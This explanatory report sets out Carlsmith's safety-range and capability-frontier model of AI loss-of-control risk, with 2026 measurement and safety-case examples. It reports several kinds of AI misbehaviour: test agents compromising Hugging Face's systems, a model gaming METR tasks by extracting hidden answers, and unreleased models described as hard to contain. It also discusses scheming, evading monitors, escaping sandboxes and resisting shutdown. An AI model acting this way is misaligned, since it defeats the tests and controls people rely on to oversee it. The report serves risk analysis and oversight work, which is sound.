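# The safety range and the capability frontier as a model of AI risk

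## The model and its parts

The safety range and the capability frontier are the two levels in a simple model of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. The capability frontier is the most capable AI a developer has built so far. The safety range is the span of capability the developer can handle safely. As long as the frontier stays within the range, the developer avoids catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith introduced the model in his March 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, part of a series on how to build AI far more capable than people without losing control of it.

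Suppose a developer makes software agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It can safely run agents up to some level of capability, say 60 on an invented scale. Up to that level, its monitoring catches agents that misbehave, the sealed environments they work in contain them, and its staff can shut any of them down. The developer's best agent is at 55, but it then trains a new one that comes out at 65. The new agent may be able to evade the monitoring or escape the sealed environment, and the developer has no dependable way to prevent it. It's possible that nothing will ever go wrong, but that now depends on how the agent happens to behave.

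Carlsmith wrote the essay while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he had worked full-time since the start of 2019. In November 2025, about eight months after the essay came out, he moved to Anthropic, which develops Claude and is one of the developers whose capability frontier the model would measure. He works there on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out Claude's intended character, and writes independently on philosophy and the future, according to Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*. In a later essay in the series, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he says that he speaks for himself and not for his employer.

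The essay presents a "highly simplified toy model", meaning one that deliberately leaves out detail to show how a few things fit together. In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he called it a "very, very toy model" and said it contained a "zillion simplifications".

### Two levels on one scale

Carlsmith defines a developer's capability frontier as "the most powerful AI systems they have developed/deployed thus far". The word "developed" means that the frontier includes systems the company has trained but never released. He uses "power" to mean both what a system is able to do and what its developer lets it do, such as which tools it can use and which networks it can reach. The same trained model is therefore more powerful with an open internet connection than without one.

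The safety range is "the most powerful AI systems that they are able to develop/deploy safely". It can be treated as everything from zero up to a top level, which is the number that matters. Carlsmith does not name the distance between this level and the capability frontier. This report uses "the gap" for that distance, which is the capability frontier minus the top of the safety range. In the example, the gap was 55 − 60 = −5 before the new agent and 65 − 60 = +5 after it. A negative gap is a margin of safety, and a positive gap means that the frontier has gone past what is safe.

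The frontier marks the most capable agent built so far, so it can rise or stand still but never fall. A developer that has overshot can switch the new agent off, which is probably wise, but it still has the trained system and knows how to make another. In the model, it can close a positive gap only by raising the safety range.

Carlsmith's diagram shows a single developer's safety range and capability frontier on one scale of capability, with a red line where the safety range ends. "The main game", he writes, is to keep the frontier within the range. In the talk he added that the game continues all the way up to superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Reaching it safely takes enough progress on safety to bring superintelligence below the red line, and enough patience to refrain from unsafe development until then. Carlsmith compares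 this to advising someone climbing Everest to keep going up and not fall. He also counts a civilization's choice not to build superintelligent agents at all as a way of avoiding failure, though it might mean giving up some of the benefits.

The catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. The first essay of the series, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes an AI system as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in a way that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, escaping from its environment, or acquiring resources without permission. Loss of control is the extreme case, where this happens on such a scale, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. This could happen without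 a coordinated coup if many systems with different aims went rogue separately and kept competing with one another while people lost control. It also doesn't require that anyone has put the system to use. At one end of Carlsmith's spectrum, a system escapes while a laboratory is only testing it under high security, which is a good reason to count unreleased systems in the frontier.

Deliberately handing power to AI does not count as loss of control in this sense, though it can make a later loss of control easier. For example, AI systems that already do most of a company's computer security work can sabotage that security more easily. Carlsmith notes that the model can also cover less serious misbehavior and other dangers that grow with capability, but he built it for loss of control.

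### What moves the levels and what tracks them

Carlsmith calls the three abilities that determine the outcome "security factors". In a comment on Carlsmith's next essay, *AI for AI safety*, the researcher John Wentworth described them more plainly than Carlsmith had: making the happy line go up, making the dangerous line not go up, and keeping track of where the lines are.

Safety progress is growth in the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, and it raises the happy line. Some of it shapes the AI system's motivations so that the system does not try to go rogue. Some of it limits the system's options so that an attempt would fail; here Carlsmith includes both controls on the system's immediate surroundings and "hardening" of the wider world, such as better defenses against hacking. A developer can also arrange incentives so that the AI gains more by cooperating. In the example,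 a better monitor might raise the top of the range from 60 to 70 and bring the new agent back inside it. Safety progress also means that reaching a given level safely takes less time and fewer resources. This matters because a company in a hurry may well skip a precaution it knows how to take if that precaution would delay it by six months.

Risk evaluation is tracking and forecasting where the frontier and the safety range lie. Its tools include tests for dangerous capabilities and motivations, forecasts of what a planned training run will produce, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to build or use. Risk evaluation does not by itself raise the frontier or the safety range, but it is valuable because it changes decisions. For example, a developer that wrongly believes its range extends to 70 will train the agent at 65, thinking it is safe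 to do so. Carlsmith concedes that risk evaluation overlaps with safety progress, since learning how to make a system safe and learning whether it is safe are much the same science.

Capability restraint is slowing, steering or stopping capability development when safety requires it. A cautious company can restrain itself, companies or countries can make commitments to one another and verify compliance, and governments can enforce rules. Shortages of computing power, money or talent restrain developers whether or not they choose to slow down, and protests and boycotts do so more weakly. The case for restraint rests on the fact that, as Carlsmith writes, "Safety progress takes time." Even with good safety research, a margin of five points disappears in fifteen months if the capability frontier climbs ten points a year and the top of the safety range climbs six.

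In 2026 "pacing" became the name for deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory, took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. Also in September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development, within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In the model's terms, they endorsed a limit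 on how fast the frontier climbs, which helps only to the extent that the safety range climbs in the meantime.

The three factors depend partly on what Carlsmith calls backdrop capacity, the general strength of a society. This includes its wealth and technology, the health and education of its people, the quality of its public discussion, how far people can trust its institutions, how well it settles conflicts, and even virtues such as prudence. A country with a competent civil service will probably write better AI rules, and one with honest public debate will probably notice trouble sooner. The influence is real but diffuse, and in the following essay Carlsmith doubts that people working on AI safety should make backdrop capacity their target.

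All of these abilities depend on work, and AI systems do a growing part of it. AI labor is cognitive work done by AI systems, such as research, testing or monitoring. It can raise either level. In Carlsmith's bad case, AI labor speeds up the building of more capable AI, which then supplies still better labor for the same purpose, until the frontier moves beyond the safety range. He hopes AI labor will do as much for safety. That depends on elicitation, which means getting an AI system to do a task as well as it can. A system may be able to find a flaw in a safety argument and still fail to do so, perhaps because nobody can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Carlsmith acknowledges that a finer model would treat elicitation and safety separately, but he leaves this refinement out.

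### The cave

Carlsmith compares the way the factors work together to an expedition into a dark cave. Toxic slime covers parts of the cave and releases poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat-lamp that melts the slime without releasing the gas, but the slime is hard to see and their flashlight is weak.

The slime represents loss of control, the heat-lamp safety progress, and the flashlight risk evaluation. Capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have melted the slime ahead. Strength in one factor does not make up for the absence of another. Explorers with a strong lamp and a dim flashlight can walk into slime they could easily have melted, while those with a bright flashlight but no restraint see the slime and walk into it anyway.

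The cave also allows for different routes, which the diagram does not. On the diagram's single scale, the only way to superintelligence is up through every level, but slime covers only parts of a cave, and a footnote to the essay mentions steering around the patches. Some ways of building a highly capable system may be much safer than others, so restraint can mean choosing a different route as well as waiting. Choosing one requires a flashlight good enough to tell the routes apart.

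### How hard the problem is and how well people respond

The position of the red line depends partly on facts that nobody chooses. Carlsmith calls the underlying technical facts that make AI easy or hard to control the problem profile. They include which kinds of training lead by default to "scheming", where an AI system deliberately works against its developers while hiding it. They also include how much performance a developer gives up by keeping an AI's reasoning in a form people can read, and which mistakes in training lead to which kinds of misbehavior. These facts are fixed, but people are uncertain what they are. A civilization's competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid loss of control. The competence profile is much more up to us, and the security factors are Carlsmith's account of what it consists of.

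The overall chance of avoiding failure combines the two. For each possible problem profile, multiply the probability that it is the real one by the probability of coping with it if it is, then add up the results:

P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure | profile)

Suppose, for illustration, that the problem has a 30% chance of being easy, a 50% chance of being middling and a 20% chance of being hard, and that civilization's chances of coping in these cases are 99%, 80% and 20%. Its overall chance of coping is then 0.297 + 0.400 + 0.040, or about 74%. A program that raises the chance in the hard case from 20% to 40% adds four percentage points to the total, while one that raises the chance in the middling case from 80% to 90% adds five. If someone more pessimistic gives the hard case a 40% probability and the middling case 30%, the same programs add eight points and three, so the program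 for the hard case becomes the higher priority.

This is why Carlsmith wants to improve competence at the margin, wherever it does the most expected good, rather than insist on safety under every possible profile. People who insist on provably safe AI may neglect more modest measures that would have worked. In his more extreme example, a sudden breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a hostile superintelligence that can easily take over. Guarding against that would push planners toward a highly coercive global government, which has its own dangers. Carlsmith still takes the hard cases seriously. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches amount to a plan to die if it is.

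In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and societies do. He therefore thinks it is wrong to picture building AI, as people sometimes do, as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In Carlsmith's formula, the second factor in each product also depends on what people do, but the first does not, because no amount of care changes which problem profile is the real one.

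The same developer using the same methods can have a very different safety range depending on how hard the problem is. The red line on the diagram sits high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard, and if AI development is safe by default there may be no line. In the earlier example, the developer's best agent was at 55 before it trained the new one, and I arbitrarily put the top of its safety range at 60. If the problem had been harder, the same monitoring and sealed environments might have sufficed only up to 40. The developer would then already have been 15 points over the line, with nothing visibly different about it. Carlsmith says his version of the diagram is "just illustrative" and makes no claim about where the line really lies or how it has been moving.

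The model can't be used to assess risk until its user supplies the content. The user must first decide what to count as capability and what chance of failure to accept as safe, since Carlsmith leaves the safety standard to the user. The next step is to estimate the safety range, the capability frontier, and how likely a gap of a given size between them is to end in catastrophe. The user can then ask how far AI labor might raise the safety range, how to check that it has, and when to hold the frontier back. After these steps, it is worth adding rival developers, each with their own frontier and safety range, and the dangers that comparing two levels on one scale leaves out.

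## Deciding what counts as capability and what counts as safe

To place a developer's best agent at 55 and the end of the developer's safety range at 60, someone has to decide what the scale measures, how competent a developer to assume, whether to count a system that is still in training, and how large a chance of catastrophe still counts as safe. Testing can't settle these questions, and any of these decisions can change the gap from negative to positive even if the system and its safeguards stay the same.

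### One scale or several

The simplest measure of capability is a single index, which is easy to follow over time and to compare between companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index as one candidate. This index combines the results of many tests into one score. The group would ideally include some private tests, to make the index harder to game, and might focus it on risky skills such as automating AI research.

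The amount of computation used to train a system is a cruder index, but developers know it early and outsiders can check it. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements about such thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that training computation alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (mean 1.20). They were most divided over whether any threshold should use it at all.

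A single index can hide the one skill that falls outside the safety range. Suppose a developer can safely handle hacking ability up to 60 and biological skill up to 50. System A scores 70 on hacking and 30 on biology, while system B scores 55 and 45. An index that averaged the two skills would give both systems 50. But A is ten points outside the safety range on hacking, and being 20 points inside it on biology doesn't make its hacking any safer. B is five points inside the range on both skills. With several axes, the gap to watch is therefore the largest one on any axis (score minus safe limit), which is +10 for A and −5 for B.

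OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was an uneven system of this kind. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates hacking and biology separately and requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in hacking, but it fell short of all the indicative thresholds for Critical in biology. For example, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on a test of predicting which altered viral shells would assemble properly. On another test, about which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI describes these biology thresholds as preliminary, and it used a survey of 14 outside experts to help choose several of them.

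Astra's Critical rating means that it needs stronger safeguards, but the rating doesn't by itself put Astra outside OpenAI's safety range. OpenAI judged that the safeguards it had built were sufficient for release. In terms of the safety-range model, the company believed it had raised the top of its range on the hacking axis far enough to cover Astra.

Carlsmith says in a footnote that the model extends "quite naturally" to many dimensions of capability, because the point is to avoid unsafe regions of capability space. Avoiding regions is more general than setting a separate limit for each skill, since skills can be dangerous in combination. A developer might safely handle a system that is strong at hacking but poor at AI research, or the reverse, but not one that is strong at both and could break out of its environment and then improve itself. The limit on each skill would then depend on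 how strong the system is at the other.

The drawback of extra axes is that each needs its own limit and has less evidence behind it. Even so, the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed favored different thresholds for different capabilities (1.06) and opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). A sensible compromise is to use an index to track how fast the frontier is moving and separate axes to judge whether a particular system is safe.

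Whichever scale the user picks, a system's place on it should reflect its tools and access, since Carlsmith counts these as part of a system's power. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and consider its access less systematically.

### What a developer can do safely

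Carlsmith defines the safety range by what a developer is "able" to develop or deploy safely. John Wentworth, who also doubts that the model should treat the two levels as separate, pointed out in his comment that this could mean at least three things. It could mean the most capable AI the company could deploy safely if it did everything right, by everyone's current best understanding. Wentworth thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field, or ever will. It could also mean the most capable AI the company could deploy safely given how well its staff actually coordinate. Or it could mean the most capable AI the company can aim for in practice without ending up dead.

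The safety range shrinks from one reading to the next. Suppose the developer whose agent is at 55 has a safety range that reaches 60 if everyone does everything right. In practice, the night shift ignores some of the monitor's alerts, and one team opens a network connection without telling the security staff. Allowing for lapses like these lowers the top of the range to 50. The company also tends to cut testing short when a competitor is about to release something, and its training runs sometimes produce a more capable system than it planned. Allowing for these problems as well lowers the top to 40. The agent's gap is −5 on the first reading, +5 on the second and +15 on the third.

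An incident in 2026 shows how much the readings can differ. OpenAI was testing AI agents on their ability to exploit software flaws, and the agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that, judging from later tests, the safeguards OpenAI already had in production would have prevented this. If so, OpenAI could have avoided the failure, in the sense that it had the means, even though the failure happened.

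A researcher who wants to know whether adequate safety methods exist needs the first reading, because it leaves out failings that better methods wouldn't fix. Someone estimating the chance of catastrophe needs the third, because a precaution protects nobody if the company skips it. The differences between the readings show how much other improvements could help. In the example, better management could recover up to ten points, and removing the pressure to hurry, along with better forecasts of training runs, could recover another ten.

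The third reading is the hardest to estimate because it requires forecasting how a company will behave under pressure. It also blurs the line between safety progress and capability restraint. One complexity Carlsmith says he leaves out is that a developer who can build something safely may still choose to build it unsafely. This suggests he means something closer to the first or second reading, with the developer's choice left outside the range. Anyone who uses the third reading risks counting the same recklessness twice, once in a lower range and again in a higher estimate of the risk.

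### Training, internal use and release

Carlsmith writes "developed/deployed" and sets aside the difference between the two, but the same system can be safe at one stage and unsafe at another. A developer might be able to safely train and test agents up to capability level 70 in a sealed environment, let its own engineers use them up to 60, and release them to the public up to 50. It could then safely train and test an agent at 65, but not let its engineers use it or release it to the public.

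Drawing the line at release makes most sense where the danger comes from users. A criminal can't misuse a model that nobody outside the company can reach, unless someone steals it. Release is also a definite event that outsiders can see, whereas they may not know what a company is training. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed strongly that developers should check systems against thresholds before deployment (1.46), agreed less strongly that they should check during training (0.83), and were neutral about checks before training begins (0.46).

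They answered in the autumn of 2024. Their order of priority looks wrong for loss of control, which can begin before a system has any customers. For severe hacking, OpenAI separates the danger from malicious users and the danger from a model taking unauthorized actions. The second danger applies to internal development as well as to release.

OpenAI acted on it while Astra was still unreleased. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28. According to the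 system card, Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI's staff could use them widely as coding agents.

An untrustworthy system may be more dangerous when a company uses it for its own AI research than when it is released as a public chat service, because in research it could sabotage safety work or train its successor to share its aims. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would therefore let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under that rule, the public would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work.

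A separate limit for each stage therefore makes sense, starting with training. The frontier and the range must then refer to the same stage. Comparing the best system in training with the range for public release makes a careful developer look reckless, while comparing the best released system with the range for sealed testing makes a reckless developer look careful.

### How much risk to accept

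No developer can bring the chance of catastrophe to zero, so "safely" has to mean "with a risk no greater than some amount". Carlsmith lets the user choose that amount, and published proposals for it differ enormously.

The AI Futures Project gives an example in which a government, relying on outside risk assessors, limits each company to a 1% existential risk per month. Failure here means the permanent disempowerment of humanity and possibly its extinction. The group assumes that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that good regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing that risk among three companies gives roughly 1% per company per month. The arithmetic works for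 18 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But a monthly limit does not cap the total. If regulation stretched the same period to 30 months and each company used its full allowance, the total would be about 60%. Keeping it to 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.57%.

The group itself calls 1% "enormously high" in one sense and compares it with the rule for American airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers that each catastrophic failure condition, typically one that destroys the aircraft and kills several people, should have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave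 a target of one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them.

A 1% risk per month, spread over roughly 730 hours, is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour. That is about 14,000 times the aviation limit for a single failure condition and 140 times the original target for all failure conditions combined. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figures cover an hour of one aircraft's flight and the AI figure covers an hour of a whole company's operations. The higher stakes make the AI figure look even worse, since aviation can survive a crash and learn from it.

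This doesn't mean AI developers should adopt the aviation number. The FAA intends it only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, and says that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Even after decades of commercial flying, the agency does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on flight crews' errors. A safety range that allows for a company's human failings needs estimates of how likely people are to make mistakes. The aviation standard's rule that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe may transfer better. A developer doesn't need to know how likely a monitor is to break to ask whether that failure alone would let an agent escape.

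The AI Futures Project justifies the 1% figure differently, as an example of what the United States might achieve on its own if other countries did not regulate adequately. The alternative in its scenario is a 75% chance of takeover. Someone who accepts that scenario could support the limit as an improvement while denying that a 1% monthly risk is safe in any ordinary sense. Calling 1% the top of the safety range would hide the difference between supporting the limit and considering it safe.

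Two other standards avoid naming a fixed probability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a risk score multiplies probability by severity, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the score infinite. The paper recommends the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer keeps adding precautions until the burden of further ones would far outweigh their benefit. This is useful guidance on how much effort to put into reducing risk, but it doesn't define where the safety range ends, because the lowest practicable risk might still be intolerable.

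The other standard is marginal risk, the extra risk a system adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly rely on it and that their baselines vary, from human performance to a company's own previous model or a competitor's. They warn that shifting baselines can let the absolute risk climb unnoticed. If the standard allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every model passed. On the diagram, the red line would move up whenever the frontier did.

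Two governments can agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether it is inside the safety range, because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Suppose the best estimate of the risk from running the agent at 55 is 0.5% a month, compared with 0.2% for an agent at 50 and 1% for one at 60. A government that tolerates 1% a month puts the top of the range at 60, so the agent is five points inside. A government that tolerates 5% over two years can accept only about 0.21% a month, which puts the top at about 50 and the agent five points outside. Under either standard, a gap of zero means the risk equals the tolerated amount, which may be substantial.

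Since evidence about the agent can't settle which government is right, it matters who makes the choice. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43, the lowest score of any statement) and, more mildly, by governments alone (−0.42). They were neutral about companies and governments setting them jointly (−0.03), and favored panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Their other answers also show distrust of companies. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

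The survey is better evidence about who should make the choice than about what to choose. Its organizers invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, and never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool. Participants gave similar, lukewarm support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), on limits from other industries (0.61) and on cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Support was also lukewarm for deriving a capability limit from a tolerated risk (0.54), the step the model depends on. Private-sector participants were neutral about this step (−0.08), while the rest were mildly in favor (0.70). The average was exactly zero on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from deployment, mainly because the experts did not trust current methods of estimating the risk.

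## Estimating where the frontier and the safety range lie

A developer can roughly locate its frontier by giving its best agent harder and harder tasks until it fails. No similar test shows where the safety range ends. In the earlier example, the best agent is at 55 and the range supposedly reaches 60, but nobody has yet built an agent above 55 to test. The developer has to argue for a limit of 60 from what it knows about today's agents and safeguards.

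Even for an agent a company already has, evidence of ability is easier to get than evidence of safety. One successful break-in proves that an agent can break in, but one test run without an escape is very weak evidence that it won't escape later. If an agent never escapes in n independent runs, those runs alone show only, with 95% confidence, that its chance of escaping on any one run is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance could still be 0.3%. If the company starts 100,000 runs a month, that could mean 300 escapes a month. Lowering that limit to one escape in a hundred months would take 30 million clean runs, and the limit would hold only if the agent acted the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

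### Measuring the frontier

The AI Futures Project suggested the Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, as a measure for pacing. Different AI systems take different tests, so a plain average would overrate the ones that took easy tests. Epoch AI instead estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every system together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. Examiners use the same method to compare candidates who took different exams.

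Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Software engineering is probably more relevant than mathematics to the risk that an agent hacks its way out of a sealed environment, and by that measure Fable 5.1 was the frontier. Newer versions of both models have since taken the top two places. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two and four other models real tasks from Epoch's work, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

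An index value has no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the length of the tasks a system can finish. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it mostly pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

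P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and H is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If H is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert 10 hours.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. The human times come from people new to the task, more like freelancers than experienced staff, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

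On November 20, 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

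That warning matters for locating the frontier. Long tasks are expensive to time, and in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's measure is therefore a better guide to how fast the frontier is moving than to where it is.

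Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't raise difficulty by the same amount each time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

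Models that cheat on tests also make the frontier harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but finding and exploiting a flaw in a test is a skill that matters a good deal for loss of control.

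The problem with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched the same month, was simpler. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The result gave only a lower bound for the frontier, so METR had to use trends and a little information from Anthropic to estimate how far above that bound the frontier lay.

Critics think the task-length measure instead overstates what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inferred from Epoch's index with figures from AI use inside companies. At 80% success, the inferred lengths are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's. METR's own new tasks also suggest that the measure overstates AI's abilities. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful,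 according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Naam's point is a strong argument against forecasts that AI will soon do years of research unaided. It's less reassuring about loss of control, because these systems are best at tasks with checkable results, such as breaking into a computer.

### Models that only their developers can use

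Carlsmith counts unreleased systems in the frontier, but most published measurements leave them out. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. METR wrote up its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 2026, and judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It published them on November 9. During those 47 days, anyone relying on published results would have placed Anthropic's frontier too low.

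If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a 47-day delay hides growth of about 35%, and a six-month delay hides a factor of about 3.2. Some models may never appear in the public record. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August it had no plan to release an internal model it called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

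By November the difference seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. If they are right, the developers' frontiers may have passed their safety ranges for internal use as well as for release. The account comes from anonymous employees and gives no measurements of the gap. But Anthropic's spokesperson accepted that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which is the premise needed to apply the safety range to internal use.

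Outsiders can see some of this if companies give them access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It later spent months examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

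*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main finding, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) At double the speed, the same publication delay leaves twice as much progress out of public view.

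### Arguing that a system is safe

Developers estimate the safety range mainly through safety cases. A safety case lists the ways a system could cause a catastrophe in a particular use and gives evidence against each. For the agent at 55, the developer might argue that training has given it no tendency to try to escape, that the monitor would catch an attempt, and that the sealed environment would hold if the monitor failed. If the argument is sound, the range reaches at least 55, but the developer still doesn't know whether it ends at 56 or at 80.

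Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers February to July in 186 pages, is one of the fullest public examples. Its section on misalignment (AI systems having aims their developer did not intend) deals mainly with Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe and pervasive misalignment, and expects little harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Other claims cover the safeguards that would limit the damage, models that someone has deliberately corrupted, and whether the company has considered the right dangers.

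Four pieces of evidence support the claim that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed the training adversarially, a review of these models' own training, and direct tests of their alignment. Anthropic grades each piece separately. It thinks the training experiments and the training review make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", but considers it "very unlikely" given all four together. Combining the evidence this way works best if the four pieces could not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that is good at hiding its aims might make both the direct tests and the reassuring experience with its predecessors unreliable.

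If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its reassurance therefore depends mostly on the misalignment being absent. As an illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance that the misalignment exists and a 60% chance that the safeguards could handle it. The chance of having a misaligned model that the safeguards can't handle is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. If the company underestimated the first figure because its tests were misleading, and it is really 15%, the result is 6% with the same safeguards.

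Anthropic lists the main ways its estimate could be wrong. Covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, models may recognize tests more often than it thinks, and misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The report raised the overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a later document on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A developer's best estimate of its safety range can fall because the developer discovers that it knew less than it thought.

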